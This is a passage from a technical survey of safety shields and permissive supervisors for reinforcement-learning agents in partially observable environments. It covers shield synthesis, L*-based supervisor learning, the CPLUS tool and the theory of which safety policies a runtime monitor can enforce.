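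Junges and colleagues illustrate this with a small maze. Three corridors that look alike run down from a top row, with the goal at the bottom of the middle one and traps at the bottom of the others. An agent has to go up when it knows it is in an outer corridor and down when it is in the middle one, but it gets the same observation in each, so no policy without memory can do both. The solver first finds a policy that wins from the top corners. In the next round, it finds one that goes up from the outer corridors and then switches to the first policy.

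If a support is winning, so is every non-empty subset of it, because fewer possible states mean fewer ways to fail. The program can therefore store only the winning supports that aren't contained in larger winning ones. While running, the supervisor tracks the current support with one bit per hidden state and checks whether the next support is contained in a stored one, so it doesn't need to write out the full automaton.

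The 12 test problems were six tasks on grids, each in two versions. These are some of the results on a single laptop core:

| Task | Hidden states | Supports | Winning supports found | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| find the exit among traps, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 4.1 × 10⁷ | 2 |
| find the exit among traps, 8 × 8 | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 30 |
| cross the grid without running out of fuel, 6 × 6 | 270 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 6 |
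| collect a valuable rock and no dangerous one, 6 × 6 | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 753 |
| catch a robot before it escapes, 7 × 7 | 4,705 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 9.2 × 10⁴ | 116 |
| keep away from patrolling robots, 7 × 7 | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 745 |

The method finished on all 12 problems. An earlier SAT method, which searches for a single policy with a preset amount of memory, solved four of them with fixed settings.

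Every region the method finds is safe, but it may miss some winning supports, in which case the supervisor is stricter than necessary. Junges and colleagues report that in their tests it found the whole winning region. Stopping the search early makes the supervisor stricter. In the patrol task, the solver took only 40 seconds to find a region that included the agent's starting point, but this region had 6.9 × 10¹⁰ supports instead of 2.9 × 10¹⁷.

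### Learning behind a shield

Carr and colleagues used these shields in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. They trained agents on the same six tasks with five learning algorithms, and the shield removed forbidden actions from the agent's options at each step. Computing a shield took between 2 and 167 seconds.

The table gives the number of episodes with a safety violation for REINFORCE, a basic learning algorithm, averaged over the six tasks. Training lasted 5,000 episodes. In the last two rows, the shield was fully active only for the first 1,000 episodes.

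| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| always on | 0 | 0 |
| switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the theorem. The other rows show how much agents learn from a shield. When the shield was suddenly switched off, agents violated the requirement in nearly half of the remaining training episodes, because they had never experienced the consequences of the actions it had blocked. The gradual phase-out applied the shield with decreasing probability, so agents could learn from occasional mistakes.

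Shielded agents also usually learned faster. In the trap maze, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield. With a shield, it reached the exit after about 47 steps on average, so it received a reward to learn from. Giving an unshielded agent the belief support as an extra input helped less than shielding and did not make the agent safe. In the same maze, an unshielded agent that also received the list of allowed actions still did worse than a shielded agent that saw only its ordinary observations.

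The shield helped little in a task where the agent has to escape from a faster robot. The shield rarely restricted the agent there, and the collisions it prevented were very unlikely anyway. An agent acting at random reached the escape door in about 1 per cent of runs without a shield and 8 per cent with one. In the fuel task, the shield did harm when episodes were very short, because it made the agent turn back to recharge. An unshielded agent could often reach the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty tank.

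### Splitting the problem into parts

The number of supports limits how large a problem a single shield can cover. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide the hidden states into regions, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and compute a shield for each. Each region's model also includes the states just across its border, where runs in that model end. If a region does not contain the goal, its local goal is to cross into a region that leads towards the overall goal. At run time, each local shield receives the part of the support that lies in its region, and the agent may take only actions that all the local shields allow.

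Computing local shields is often much faster than computing a single shield. For the trap maze on a 10 × 10 grid, it took 55 seconds instead of 598, and on a 16 × 16 grid it took 1,504 instead of 6,314. On a 20 × 20 grid, the local shields took 1,605 seconds, while the single shield was not finished after 10⁵ seconds. The largest problem with a stated size had 49,235 hidden states and took 4,601 seconds.

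The paper claims that the method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than before, but its results show a much smaller increase in the number of hidden states. In the task of catching a robot, the largest problem grew from 9,690 states to 49,235, about fivefold, and in the other tasks with stated sizes the increase was smaller.

Agents with local shields had no violations and, after training, succeeded in 95 per cent of runs, the same as agents with a single shield. During training they succeeded in 75 per cent of runs, compared with 90 per cent for agents with a single shield. Unshielded agents succeeded in 40 per cent of runs after training. The violation counts for unshielded agents are probably not a new measurement, because they are identical to those in the 2022 paper, even though that paper averaged over six tasks and this one covers four.

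The paper proves that no run allowed by all the local shields reaches a bad state. It does not prove that the local shields always agree on at least one action, so the combined supervisor may leave the agent with no allowed action. Suppose a designer splits the tiger problem into one region for tiger-left and one for tiger-right. When both positions are possible, one local shield allows listening or opening the right-hand door, and the other allows listening or opening the left-hand door. Together they allow only listening, which is correct. But if the agent could listen only once and then had to open a door, the two shields would have no allowed action in common. A single shield computed for the whole problem would have shown in advance that no safe policy exists.

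## Learning a supervisor automaton from queries

When the limit on risk is positive, there is no greatest supervisor to compute, because permitting some actions can leave too little of the allowed risk to permit others. A designer therefore has to search among many candidates. Zhang and colleagues search with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an unknown regular language by asking questions about it.

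### How L* works

L* has two parties, a learner and a teacher, and both can be programs. The learner knows the alphabet and looks for the smallest DFA that accepts a language U. It has two kinds of question:

- A membership query presents a string. The teacher answers whether the string is in U.
- A conjecture, or equivalence query, presents a DFA. The teacher either confirms that it accepts exactly U or returns a counterexample, which is a string that the DFA classifies wrongly.

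The learner keeps the answers in an observation table. The table has a row for each string in a prefix-closed set Y and each one-letter extension of those strings, and a column for each ending in a set E. The entry for row y and column e is 1 if the string ye is in U, and 0 otherwise. Two strings with different rows must lead to different states of the DFA, because adding some ending to both puts exactly one of them in U. The learner assumes that strings with equal rows lead to the same state until it learns otherwise.

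The table must be closed and consistent before the learner can make a conjecture. It is closed if the row of every one-letter extension of a string in Y is also the row of some string in Y. If it isn't closed, the learner adds an extension whose row is missing to Y. The table is consistent if any two strings in Y with equal rows still have equal rows when the same letter is appended to both. If it isn't consistent, the learner adds a column that separates two such strings. The distinct rows of Y then become the states, the letter α leads from the row of y to the row of yα, and a state is accepting if its row has a 1 in the column for the empty string ε.

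For example, suppose a machine can wait (w) or move (m), and U contains the strings in which it never moves twice in a row. The learner starts with ε as its only member of Y and only column. The strings ε, w and m are all in U, so all rows are equal and the first conjecture is a DFA with one state that accepts everything. The teacher returns mm. The learner adds m and mm to Y and finds an inconsistency: ε and m have equal rows, but adding an m to each gives m, which is in U, and mm, which is not. It therefore adds the column m:

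| String | ε | m |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 1 |
| m | 1 | 0 |
| mm | 0 | 0 |
| w | 1 | 1 |
| mw | 1 | 1 |
| mmw | 0 | 0 |
| mmm | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows are the members of Y, and they are all different, so the second conjecture has three states: free to move, just moved, and rejected. This conjecture is correct, and the learner has asked 11 membership queries and made two conjectures in total.

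The method works because of the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Two strings are equivalent if appending any given string to both puts both in U or leaves both outside it. U is regular exactly when this relation has finitely many classes, and the smallest DFA has one state per class. Each counterexample reveals at least one more class, so the learner needs at most n conjectures for a language with n classes. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) restates Angluin's result that the running time is polynomial in n and the length of the longest counterexample.

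In "A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean", Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026) used a proof assistant to prove these properties for a running program. In their proof, learning terminates if all the teacher's answers agree with one regular language and its counterexamples are genuine. The learned automaton is correct only if the teacher also never confirms a wrong conjecture.

### A teacher that answers from a risk limit

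In ordinary L*, the target language U exists before learning starts. A supervisor designer has only a POMDP, a horizon k and a limit p, so Zhang and colleagues had to construct a teacher from these.

The procedure first computes the lowest and highest risk that any policy can have, and a policy that attains each. If the highest risk is within the limit or the lowest is above it, the procedure stops with a trivial answer. In the tiger problem, the lowest risk is 0, the highest is 0.85 and the limit is 0.1, so learning goes ahead. The procedure keeps the least risky policy, which always listens, for later use.

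For a membership query, the teacher treats the string of observation-action pairs as a plan for a single sequence of observations. It computes the probability that these observations occur and the bad event happens when the agent takes the string's actions. This requires only a Markov chain, because the string fixes every action. The answer is yes if the probability is within the limit. For strings longer than k, the teacher uses only the first k pairs.

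These are the results for some strings in the tiger problem, all of which begin with a first listen:

| What follows the first listen | Risk from this string | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| hear-left, open right | 0.075 | yes |
| hear-left, open left | 0.425 | no |
| hear-left, listen, hear-left, open right | 0.01125 | yes |
| hear-left, listen, hear-left, open left | 0.36125 | no |
| hear-left, listen, hear-right, open either door | 0.06375 | yes |

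A yes to a membership query means only that the string does not break the risk limit by itself. The strings that pass, together with their mirror images, make up the supervisor that combines both early permissions, and that supervisor's worst-case risk of 0.15 is over the limit. The check on each conjecture therefore has to find violations that the membership test does not detect.

### Three checks on a conjecture

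The teacher puts each conjectured automaton through three checks, in this order:

1. Does it allow everything that the least risky policy does? If not, the counterexample is a string of that policy which the automaton wrongly rejects.
2. Is it non-blocking? If the agent can reach a point with no allowed action, the teacher looks at the string that leads there. If the learner has not yet asked about the possible next actions, the teacher returns the string so that it will ask. If the learner has asked and every action failed, the teacher forbids the strings that lead to the dead end, and repeats this for any new dead ends.
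3. Is the worst-case risk within the limit? If not, the teacher takes the most dangerous planner that the automaton allows, computes how much risk each of its strings contributes, and forbids the string that contributes most. It passes over any string that the least risky policy needs.

When the second or third check forbids a string, the learner changes the table entries for that string and all strings that begin with it from 1 to 0. It then adds the counterexample and its prefixes as rows, asks the new membership queries and makes another conjecture.

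So the teacher sometimes changes an earlier answer, which a teacher in ordinary L* never does. Neither Mascherbauer and Aichernig's proof, which assumes one fixed language throughout, nor Angluin's polynomial bound covers this case. Zhang and colleagues argue separately that learning terminates, because there are finitely many strings up to the horizon and an answer can change from yes to no but never back.

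### The five-state example

Zhang and colleagues show the whole procedure on their five-state POMDP, where the limit on failing within three steps is 0.28. They number its six letters:

- 1, 2 and 3 stand for observing z₁ and then taking a₁, a₂ or a₃;
- 4, 5 and 6 stand for observing z₂ and then taking a₁, a₂ or a₃.

The string 124, for instance, is ⟨z₁, a₁⟩⟨z₁, a₂⟩⟨z₂, a₁⟩. Neither trivial answer applies here, and the procedure needs six iterations.

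| Iteration | Failed check | Worst-case risk | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | least risky policy | not yet checked | 13 |
| 2 | non-blocking | not yet checked | 11 |
| 3 | risk | 0.919 | 124 |
| 4 | risk | 0.388 | 121 |
| 5 | risk | over 0.28 | 123 |
| 6 | none | 0.271 | none |

The first conjecture fails because the learner overgeneralises. Starting with a₃ breaks the limit, and because the strings ε and 1 have equal rows so far, the automaton also forbids a₃ after a₁. But the least risky policy takes a₃ there, so the teacher returns 13 as a counterexample. In the second iteration, the teacher finds the dead end that follows two a₁s in a row and forbids 11, 14, 41 and 44.

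The string 124 is also an error of generalisation. Its risk is 0.2916, so it would have failed the membership test, but the learner had never queried it. Adding it to the table makes the learner query 12 followed by each of the six possible letters, and 126 fails too. By the next conjecture, the worst-case risk drops from 0.919 to 0.388.

The teacher forbids the last two strings, 121 and 123, for a different reason. Both pass the membership test, and 121 has a risk of only 0.1179, well under the limit, but the total risk is too high and some strings must be removed to reduce it. After the string 12, the finished supervisor allows the agent only action a₂, whichever observation comes next.

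### How a harmless permission gets lost

Zhang and colleagues prove that the procedure is sound and complete. It is sound because it returns an automaton only after all three checks have passed. It is complete, meaning that it returns a supervisor whenever one exists, because the first check keeps the least risky policy in the automaton and the later checks never remove it.

This is a weak form of completeness. In the worst case, the learned supervisor allows only the least risky policy, which in the tiger problem would mean listening forever. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee permissiveness. They write that the best choice of which strings to remove, when several together break the limit, is "still a research question".

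The tiger problem illustrates a possible effect of the rule of removing the largest contributor. The example starts from the conjecture with a worst-case risk of 0.15 and treats a string as complete once the agent opens a door, since nothing later matters. It also assumes that when several planners are equally dangerous, the teacher picks the one that opens a door earliest.

The most dangerous planner then opens a door after its first report, whatever it hears. The two strings contribute 0.075 each, and the teacher forbids one of them, for example opening the right-hand door after hear-left. The worst case stays at 0.15, because after hear-left a planner can listen again and then open a door, and the resulting strings together contribute the same 0.075. Opening the left-hand door after hear-right is now the largest single contributor, so the teacher forbids that too, but the worst case remains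 0.15. The largest contributors are now the strings with conflicting reports, at 0.06375 each. Once the teacher has forbidden opening either door after one conflicting pair, for example hear-left followed by hear-right, the worst case falls to 0.08625 and the procedure stops.

The finished supervisor allows 12 policies. It could also allow the agent to open the left-hand door after a first hear-right, which would raise the number to 14 and leave the worst case at 0.08625. The procedure removed that permission in its second step, although doing so achieved nothing, and could not restore it because an answer never changes from no back to yes. A designer could fix this by trying to restore the forbidden strings one at a time at the end, with a new risk check for each, much as the log-based shields add choices.

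The difficulty does not arise in systems without probabilities. *Synthesis of Supervisors for Unknown Plant Models Using Active Learning* (Farooqui, 2019) modifies L* to query both a simulation of a discrete-event system and a specification. The modified algorithm learns the maximally permissive controllable supervisor.

### What a sampled estimate does to the guarantee

The proof of soundness assumes that the third check finds the true worst case. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate it by simulation, with their modified version of POMCP. The program builds a tree of histories and stores for each history h and action a the number of visits, N(ha), and the average outcome, V(ha). One simulation goes as follows:

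1. At a history that is already in the tree, the program takes the allowed action with the largest value of V(ha) + c·√(log N(h)/N(ha)). The second term is a bonus for actions it has seldom tried, and the constant c sets its weight.
2. On reaching a history that is not in the tree, it adds the history and chooses the remaining actions by a simple rule, usually at random.
3. After k steps, the outcome is the probability, given the history, that the bad event has happened. The program adds this to the averages along the path.

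The estimate of the worst-case risk is the average outcome at the root. That average includes all the runs in which the program was exploring or had not yet found the most dangerous actions. No run can have a higher expected outcome than the worst planner's, so the estimate is too low on average, and a supervisor that exceeds the risk limit can pass. Suppose the worst case is 0.15, and 90 per cent of the simulated runs follow the worst planner while the rest never open a door. The estimate is then 0.135, and the supervisor would wrongly pass a limit of 0.14.

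More simulations shrink the error, but the guarantee on how fast is weaker than Zhang and colleagues state. They use an error bound from the original analysis of this selection rule, called UCT. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found that the proof in that analysis is incomplete. It requires outcomes to be conditionally independent, but in a tree each outcome depends on choices the program made further down, based on earlier runs. They repaired the result by replacing the logarithmic bonus with one that grows faster, in proportion to N(h)^(1/4)/N(ha)^(1/2). With this bonus, the sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n simulations.

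*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes that this repair covers only problems in which actions have predictable results. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2024) extends the 1/√n rate to random transitions, using a different averaging method. The planner that Zhang and colleagues describe uses the old bonus.

The search can also need an impractical number of simulations. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2014) constructs a tree of depth D in which one sequence of choices leads to an outcome of 1. Leaving the sequence at the first step gives (D − 1)/D, at the second (D − 2)/D, and so on, so the right path looks worse the further the search follows it. Even with a more exploratory bonus than UCT's, a search of depth 20 needs at least 10¹⁵⁶⁸³⁷ runs to find the 1, and UCT itself does worse. If the outcomes were risks and the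 limit were 0.97, the search would estimate the highest risk at about 0.95 and approve the supervisor, even though some planner would have a risk of 1.

An estimate can still prove that a supervisor is unsafe, because if the search finds a dangerous policy, the designer can compute that policy's exact risk from a Markov chain. A failed search does not prove that the supervisor is safe, so final approval still requires an exact check. The five-state example does not test the estimate, because Zhang and colleagues designed it so that the worst case is easy to work out.

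### Cost, and the evidence so far

Learning takes at most twice as many iterations as there are possible strings, and the number of membership queries is at most proportional to k·|Σ|ᵏ. The running time is exponential in the horizon but polynomial in the size of the POMDP. The example, with six letters and a horizon of three, has 259 possible strings, including the empty one, and needed six iterations. With a horizon of 10, six letters give over 60 million full-length strings. Zhang and colleagues argue that the bound is rarely reached, because forbidding a string also forbids all its continuations.

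In 2017 they were still using separate packages for L*, finding counterexamples and POMCP, and planned to combine them. Two journal papers followed. In *Permissive Supervisor Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes Through Learning*, Wu, Zhang and Lin (2019) treat the fully observed case. They learn a separate local supervisor for each part of a system, which avoids building a model of the whole. In the 2021 paper, Wu and colleagues return to partial observation and validate the algorithm with a case study on human-robot collaboration.

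Chakraborty and colleagues object that this 2021 version of the method has only one hand-made example and no available implementation, so they either count the human–robot study as that example or disregard it. They also describe the method's aim as computing a most permissive policy, which is too generous. The method can return a supervisor that is far from most permissive, as its inventors acknowledge.

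### CPLUS: sampling proposes, a model checker certifies

Chakraborty and colleagues use L* differently in CPLUS (Counterexample-guided Policy Learning Using Sampling). CPLUS learns a controller that picks a single action at each step and must avoid the bad states forever with probability greater than a threshold α. Because the controller leaves no choice of action, checking this requirement exactly takes polynomial time, even without a horizon.

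The rows and columns of the table are now sequences of observations, and the entries are actions instead of ones and zeros. To fill in an entry, the learner queries a planner, DESPOT, for the action to take after a given history. DESPOT samples possible futures and picks the action with the best estimated result. CPLUS stores each answer so that random variation in the sampling can't produce two different actions for the same history.

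Once the table is closed, CPLUS builds a controller from it and passes the controller to Storm, a model checker that computes its exact probability of staying safe. If the probability is above α, CPLUS returns the controller. Otherwise, Storm returns a finite set of runs that end in a bad state and whose total probability is too high. CPLUS searches these runs for a point where the controller and the planner choose different actions, and adds a column to the table that captures the difference. If there is no such point, the violation comes from the planner's own policy, and CPLUS reports failure.

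The paper illustrates this with a robot on a grid of four columns and three rows. The robot sees only the colour of its cell, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it in place. It must stay on the grid and off the bad cells with probability above 0.7. From the planner's first answer, CPLUS builds a controller that always moves right. Storm finds that four successful moves, with probability 0.9⁴ or about 0.66, take the robot off the grid. The planner would have moved up at the fourth step. The next controller has four nodes and moves right three times, then back and forth between two safe cells. This keeps the robot safe with probability 0.9³, or 0.729, and Storm confirms that the controller meets the requirement.

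Sampling is safer here than in the method of Zhang and colleagues. A poor sample can slow CPLUS down or make it miss a solution, but it can't make an unsafe controller pass, because CPLUS uses an exact computation for the final check.

Completeness is also conditional. CPLUS is certain to finish if the planner's answers follow some finite-memory policy that beats the threshold by a margin. The margin is needed because DESPOT maximises discounted rewards, in which later events count for less. Chakraborty and colleagues give a reward of −1 for reaching a bad state, so the discounted total approaches minus the probability of failure as the discount factor approaches 1. In the experiments they left the factor at its default of 0.95, which gives a failure 50 steps ahead less than 8 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. They acknowledge that they did not calculate the resulting error for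 each task.

### How CPLUS compares with Storm and Paynt

Chakraborty and colleagues compared CPLUS with Storm's own solver, which explores a finite part of the space of beliefs, and Paynt, an established tool like Storm, which tries out controllers of increasing size. In *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs*, Andriushchenko describes Paynt's approach as two nested stages, where the outer stage fixes a set of candidate controllers and the inner stage searches it. All three tools had 10 minutes per task.

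On randomly generated grids with holes, Paynt won easily. There were five grids of each size, and the robot had to avoid the holes forever. With a threshold of 0.2, Paynt and CPLUS both solved all 20 grids. With a threshold of 0.5, the number of grids solved was:

| Grid size | CPLUS | Paynt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 × 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 15 × 15 | 1 | 5 |
| 20 × 20 | 0 | 4 |

Single-node controllers were enough on these grids. Paynt found them in about a hundredth of a second or less, while CPLUS took three to seven seconds when it succeeded. Storm spent about four to six minutes on each grid size and never found a policy with a guaranteed probability of safety above zero. The thresholds are also lenient for a safety requirement, since a controller that fails almost half the time meets even the stricter one.

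In most of the other tasks, the agent has to reach a goal, sometimes while avoiding bad states. In the card games, the agent draws cards at random from a small deck and has to work out which card is missing or duplicated. The table gives the time each tool needed to reach the threshold, with the number of nodes in CPLUS's controller in brackets.

| Task | Threshold | CPLUS | Paynt | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
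| corridor, 50 steps right, then down | 0.99 | 139 s (53) | not solved | 1 s |
| missing card, 5 cards | 0.5 | 45 s (118) | not solved | 8 s |
| duplicated card, 5 cards | 0.5 | not solved | not solved | 93 s |
| duplicated card, 3 cards, no deadline | 0.5 | 9 s (12) | not solved | 183 s |
| cheese maze with unreliable moves | 0.8 | 8 s (14) | 0.01 s | 232 s |
| rover that has to refuel | 0.5 | 5 s (3) | 0.07 s | 289 s |
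| rover that collects rocks | 0.5 | 33 s (12) | 0.05 s | 7 s |

CPLUS solved 14 of the 15 tasks in the main comparison, Paynt solved 10 and Storm solved all 15. On each task, Storm or Paynt reached the threshold sooner than CPLUS. In the extended results, CPLUS beat both on the three-card game without a deadline. Paynt fails when a task needs a controller with more than a few nodes, because the number of possible controllers grows exponentially with their size. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore recommend CPLUS as one tool among several.

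The advantage of CPLUS over Storm is that it produces a compact controller. For the refuelling rover, Storm explored 26 million beliefs, while CPLUS needed a controller with three nodes. CPLUS can also take the answers to its queries from a policy that Storm has already computed. In the five-card game with a missing card, this reduced the CPLUS controller from 118 nodes to 47, compared with 919 beliefs in Storm's own solution.

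CPLUS slows down as the number of observations grows, because it must extend every row of the table once for each observation. Learning a permissive supervisor would slow down more, because its letters are observation-action pairs. In the tiger problem, CPLUS would extend each row by 4 observations, while the method of Zhang and colleagues extends each row by 12 pairs.

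## Requirements that no such automaton can enforce

A supervisor, whether calculated or learned from queries, is a finite automaton that accepts a prefix-closed set of strings of observation-action pairs. Some requirements cannot be expressed in this form, so no supervisor exists for them. Often a stricter requirement can be, and the designer has to decide whether the extra strictness is acceptable.

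### Safety and liveness

Suppose a robot has two actions, inspect and report. The designer wants it to report eventually but doesn't mind when. The supervisor must therefore allow any number of inspections before a report. Because the supervisor's language is prefix-closed, it must also accept every string that consists only of inspections. A planner that inspects forever produces only such strings, so the supervisor never stops it.

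A supervisor can, however, make the robot report within its first k actions. The automaton counts the actions without a report, and after k − 1 of them it allows only "report". The count takes k accepting states, and the automaton also needs one accepting state for "has reported" and the sink.

The first requirement is a liveness property and the second is a safety property. Let P be a set of infinite runs:

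- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite initial part that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite string has some continuation in P.

A robot that must produce a report within k actions has failed once it takes k actions without one, but if the report is only required eventually, no number of inspections violates the requirement, because a report could still follow. Every requirement on single runs is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, in "open a door only after two agreeing reports, and open one eventually", the first half is a safety property, which a supervisor can enforce. The second half is a liveness property, which needs something else, such as a fair planner.

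A supervisor automaton allows an infinite run exactly when it accepts every finite prefix of that run. If it excludes a run, it does so after finitely many steps, and no continuation from that point is possible. The infinite runs it allows therefore form a safety property.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves the corresponding result for execution monitors, which watch a program's steps and stop it if the next step would violate a security policy. Firewalls and most access checks in operating systems work this way. Such a monitor must evaluate each run independently of other runs. It must stop a run whose steps so far are unacceptable, even if later steps could make the run acceptable, because the program might end there. It must also reject every unacceptable run after finitely many steps. These conditions imply that execution monitors can enforce only safety properties.

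Schneider describes such policies with security automata, which may be nondeterministic and have infinitely many states. For example, a security automaton that forbids a program to send messages after reading a file has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the second has no transition for sending. A supervisor automaton is a deterministic, finite version of a security automaton whose letters pair each action with an observation.

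In another of Schneider's examples of a safety property, a seller whose customer has paid may do nothing except serve that customer. This does not guarantee service, because the seller can satisfy the property by stopping. The reporting robot can likewise satisfy its requirement without reporting if its planner can stop choosing actions. Zhang and colleagues assume that the planner picks an allowed action at every step, and the deadline of k actions depends on that assumption.

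### Deadlines that depend on a clock

Even a safety property may be unenforceable if its violations come from events that nobody can prevent. Schneider notes that a monitor can limit how many steps a user waits for a resource, but not how many seconds, because time continues to pass after the program is stopped.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), made this precise by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. They compare two rules about clock ticks:

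- After a failure, nobody may log in until more than three ticks have passed.
- Every request must lead to a delivery before the fourth tick after it.

Both are safety properties. A monitor can enforce the first by blocking logins, but it cannot enforce the second, because a run with a request and three ticks is still acceptable and the next event may be a fourth tick, which the monitor cannot block. For a property to be enforceable, Basin and colleagues require every violating run to have a finite initial part that no continuation can make acceptable and that ends in an event the monitor can block. Ramadge and Wonham's controllability condition serves the same purpose.

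Whether a supervisor automaton can enforce the delivery rule depends on how often the agent acts. If the agent has to respond to each tick before the next one, the supervisor can enforce the rule by forbidding every action except "deliver" after the third tick. If some other action can last two ticks, the supervisor must also forbid the agent to start that action after the second tick, since the fourth tick might arrive before the action ends.

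A supervisor can force the agent to attempt an action but cannot guarantee that the attempt succeeds. Suppose each report gets through with probability 0.9, independently of the others. No fixed number of attempts makes it certain that a report arrives, but three attempts reduce the probability that none arrives to 0.001. The designer can therefore replace the requirement "a report arrives" with a limit on the probability of failure and check that limit against the model.

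A supervisor automaton may also be unable to enforce two requirements together, even if it can enforce each alone. Forbidding more runs never violates a safety property, and Schneider points out that two monitors running side by side enforce both policies. If the policies conflict, the monitors stop the program. But a supervisor automaton must leave the agent an allowed action, so it cannot enforce both "report within five actions" and "never report without approval" if the approval may arrive late. The designer would need to add a harmless third option, such as reporting that approval is missing.

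### Delaying an action instead of forbidding it

An edit automaton can do more than stop a run. It can hold back an action, carry it out later, or insert an action that the agent did not propose. This lets it enforce some requirements that are not safety properties.

No finite string violates the requirement "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because a confirmation could always come next. An edit automaton enforces it by holding each payment until the agent confirms, then carrying out both together. If the agent never confirms, the payment never happens, so no payment remains unconfirmed.

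A supervisor that must decide immediately cannot enforce the requirement that an agent confirm each payment after making it. If the supervisor allows the payment, the agent may never confirm it, and the supervisor cannot take the money back. If it forbids the payment, it also stops an agent that would have confirmed.

Delaying an action may not work even where it is technically possible, because in a POMDP the next observation depends on what the agent has just done. If the agent needs a receipt before it can confirm, and the receipt arrives only after payment, an edit automaton that holds back the payment until the agent confirms will wait forever.

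A designer can use a supervisor automaton to enforce a stricter rule by allowing only "confirm" as the next action after each payment. The stricter rule is a safety property, and it implies the original requirement if the agent keeps acting and can always confirm. But the agent can no longer check the recipient's details or do anything else between paying and confirming.

### What a gate can enforce

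Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives an exact answer for gates that check an agent's actions before they take effect. When the agent proposes an action, the gate either allows it or blocks it, and a blocked action has no outside effect. Ray requires a gate to be:

- sound, meaning that the actions carried out comply with the policy P, whatever the agent proposes;
- transparent, meaning that if the agent's proposals already comply with P, the gate changes none of them.

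A finite string is a good prefix for a policy P if some continuation of it satisfies P. By Ray's theorem, a gate can enforce a non-empty policy P exactly when P is a safety property and the gate has enough memory and information to recognise the good prefixes. For a gate with finitely many states and a finite alphabet, this means the good prefixes form a regular language.

One direction of the proof constructs the gate, which runs a recogniser for good prefixes and blocks any action that would lead to a string outside that set. The gate is sound because a run can violate a safety property only through a prefix that no continuation can make compliant, and the gate prevents every such prefix. A compliant run contains no such prefix, so the gate blocks none of its actions and is also transparent.

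For the other direction, suppose a gate enforces P, but P is not a safety property. Then there is a run x that violates P even though every finite initial part of it has a compliant continuation. Let the agent propose the actions of x one at a time. At each step, some compliant run has the same history and proposed action as x. Transparency requires the gate to allow the action in that run, so the gate also allows it in x, where it has seen the same things. The gate therefore lets the whole of x through and is not sound.

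We still need to show that the gate can recognise the good prefixes. We test a finite string by proposing its actions to the gate in order, and accept the string if the gate allows them all. Transparency ensures that every good prefix passes, and soundness ensures that no other string does.

This proof needs a stronger definition of soundness than Ray's formal one, which requires only that the executed actions never form a string that has no continuation satisfying P. The payment rule has no such strings, so a gate that allows everything would count as enforcing it. The theorem holds if soundness also requires every infinite run the gate allows to satisfy P.

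Ray also shows that being able to replace actions or decide at random does not let gates enforce any more policies. Replacing an action can still make the gate less disruptive if a harmless substitute achieves most of the original action's purpose.

### A rule that needs unlimited memory

In the tiger problem with no limit on listening, no finite automaton can exactly enforce the rule that the agent may always listen, but may open a door only when reports placing the tiger behind the other door outnumber the opposite reports by at least two. The rule is still a safety property, because each violation happens at the moment the agent opens a door.

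To see why, suppose one run begins with n hear-lefts and another with a larger number, n′, where both numbers are at least three. Each run continues with n′ − 2 hear-rights. In the run that began with n′ hear-lefts, the lead is then exactly two, so the rule allows the agent to open the right-hand door. In the other run the lead is smaller, so the rule forbids opening that door. The automaton must therefore have been in different states after n and n′ hear-lefts. This holds for every such pair of numbers, so the automaton would need infinitely many states.

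No such automaton can enforce this requirement because the agent may keep listening, so the lead can grow without limit. When the agent had to open the door as soon as the lead reached two, the counter needed only five accepting states. Every such rule is also regular if the number of actions the agent takes is fixed.

Without a time limit, the designer can choose a stricter rule that is regular. For example, the supervisor could forbid listening once the lead reaches ten, so that the agent has to open the indicated door, which is almost never the wrong one. This rule takes 19 accepting states, one for each lead from −9 to +9.

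This rule is, if anything, too strict, whereas the counter clipped at two sometimes let the agent open a door that the lead rule forbids.

Raising the cap from ten to 11 allows more strings, and so does each further increase. Any finite automaton that enforces the lead rule must forbid some string that the rule allows, and a designer can always build a larger one that allows that string. So no finite supervisor is the most permissive, even though the rule contains no probability limit.

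Schneider gives another example, a rule that a variable must always equal the sum of its earlier values. A monitor enforcing this rule must store a total that may grow without bound. Schneider still expects finite memory to be enough in practice, because the security policies that real systems enforce need only modest amounts.

### Why one good policy needs only finite memory

Chakraborty and colleagues proved that if any policy exceeds a safety threshold α, some finite-memory policy does too. The lead rule is consistent with this theorem, which guarantees only that one such policy exists, whereas a permissive supervisor has to keep track of everything a planner might choose to do.

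The proof depends on the fact that a run that stays safe forever reaches, with probability 1, the set W of beliefs from which the agent can stay safe with certainty. From any belief outside W, every policy has at least some fixed positive probability η of failing within some fixed number N of steps, unless the agent reaches W first. The probability of staying safe for kN steps without reaching W is therefore at most (1 − η)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

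The finite-memory policy copies the original for only a limited number of steps, so it may be slightly less safe. The proof therefore works for "greater than α" but not for "at least α".

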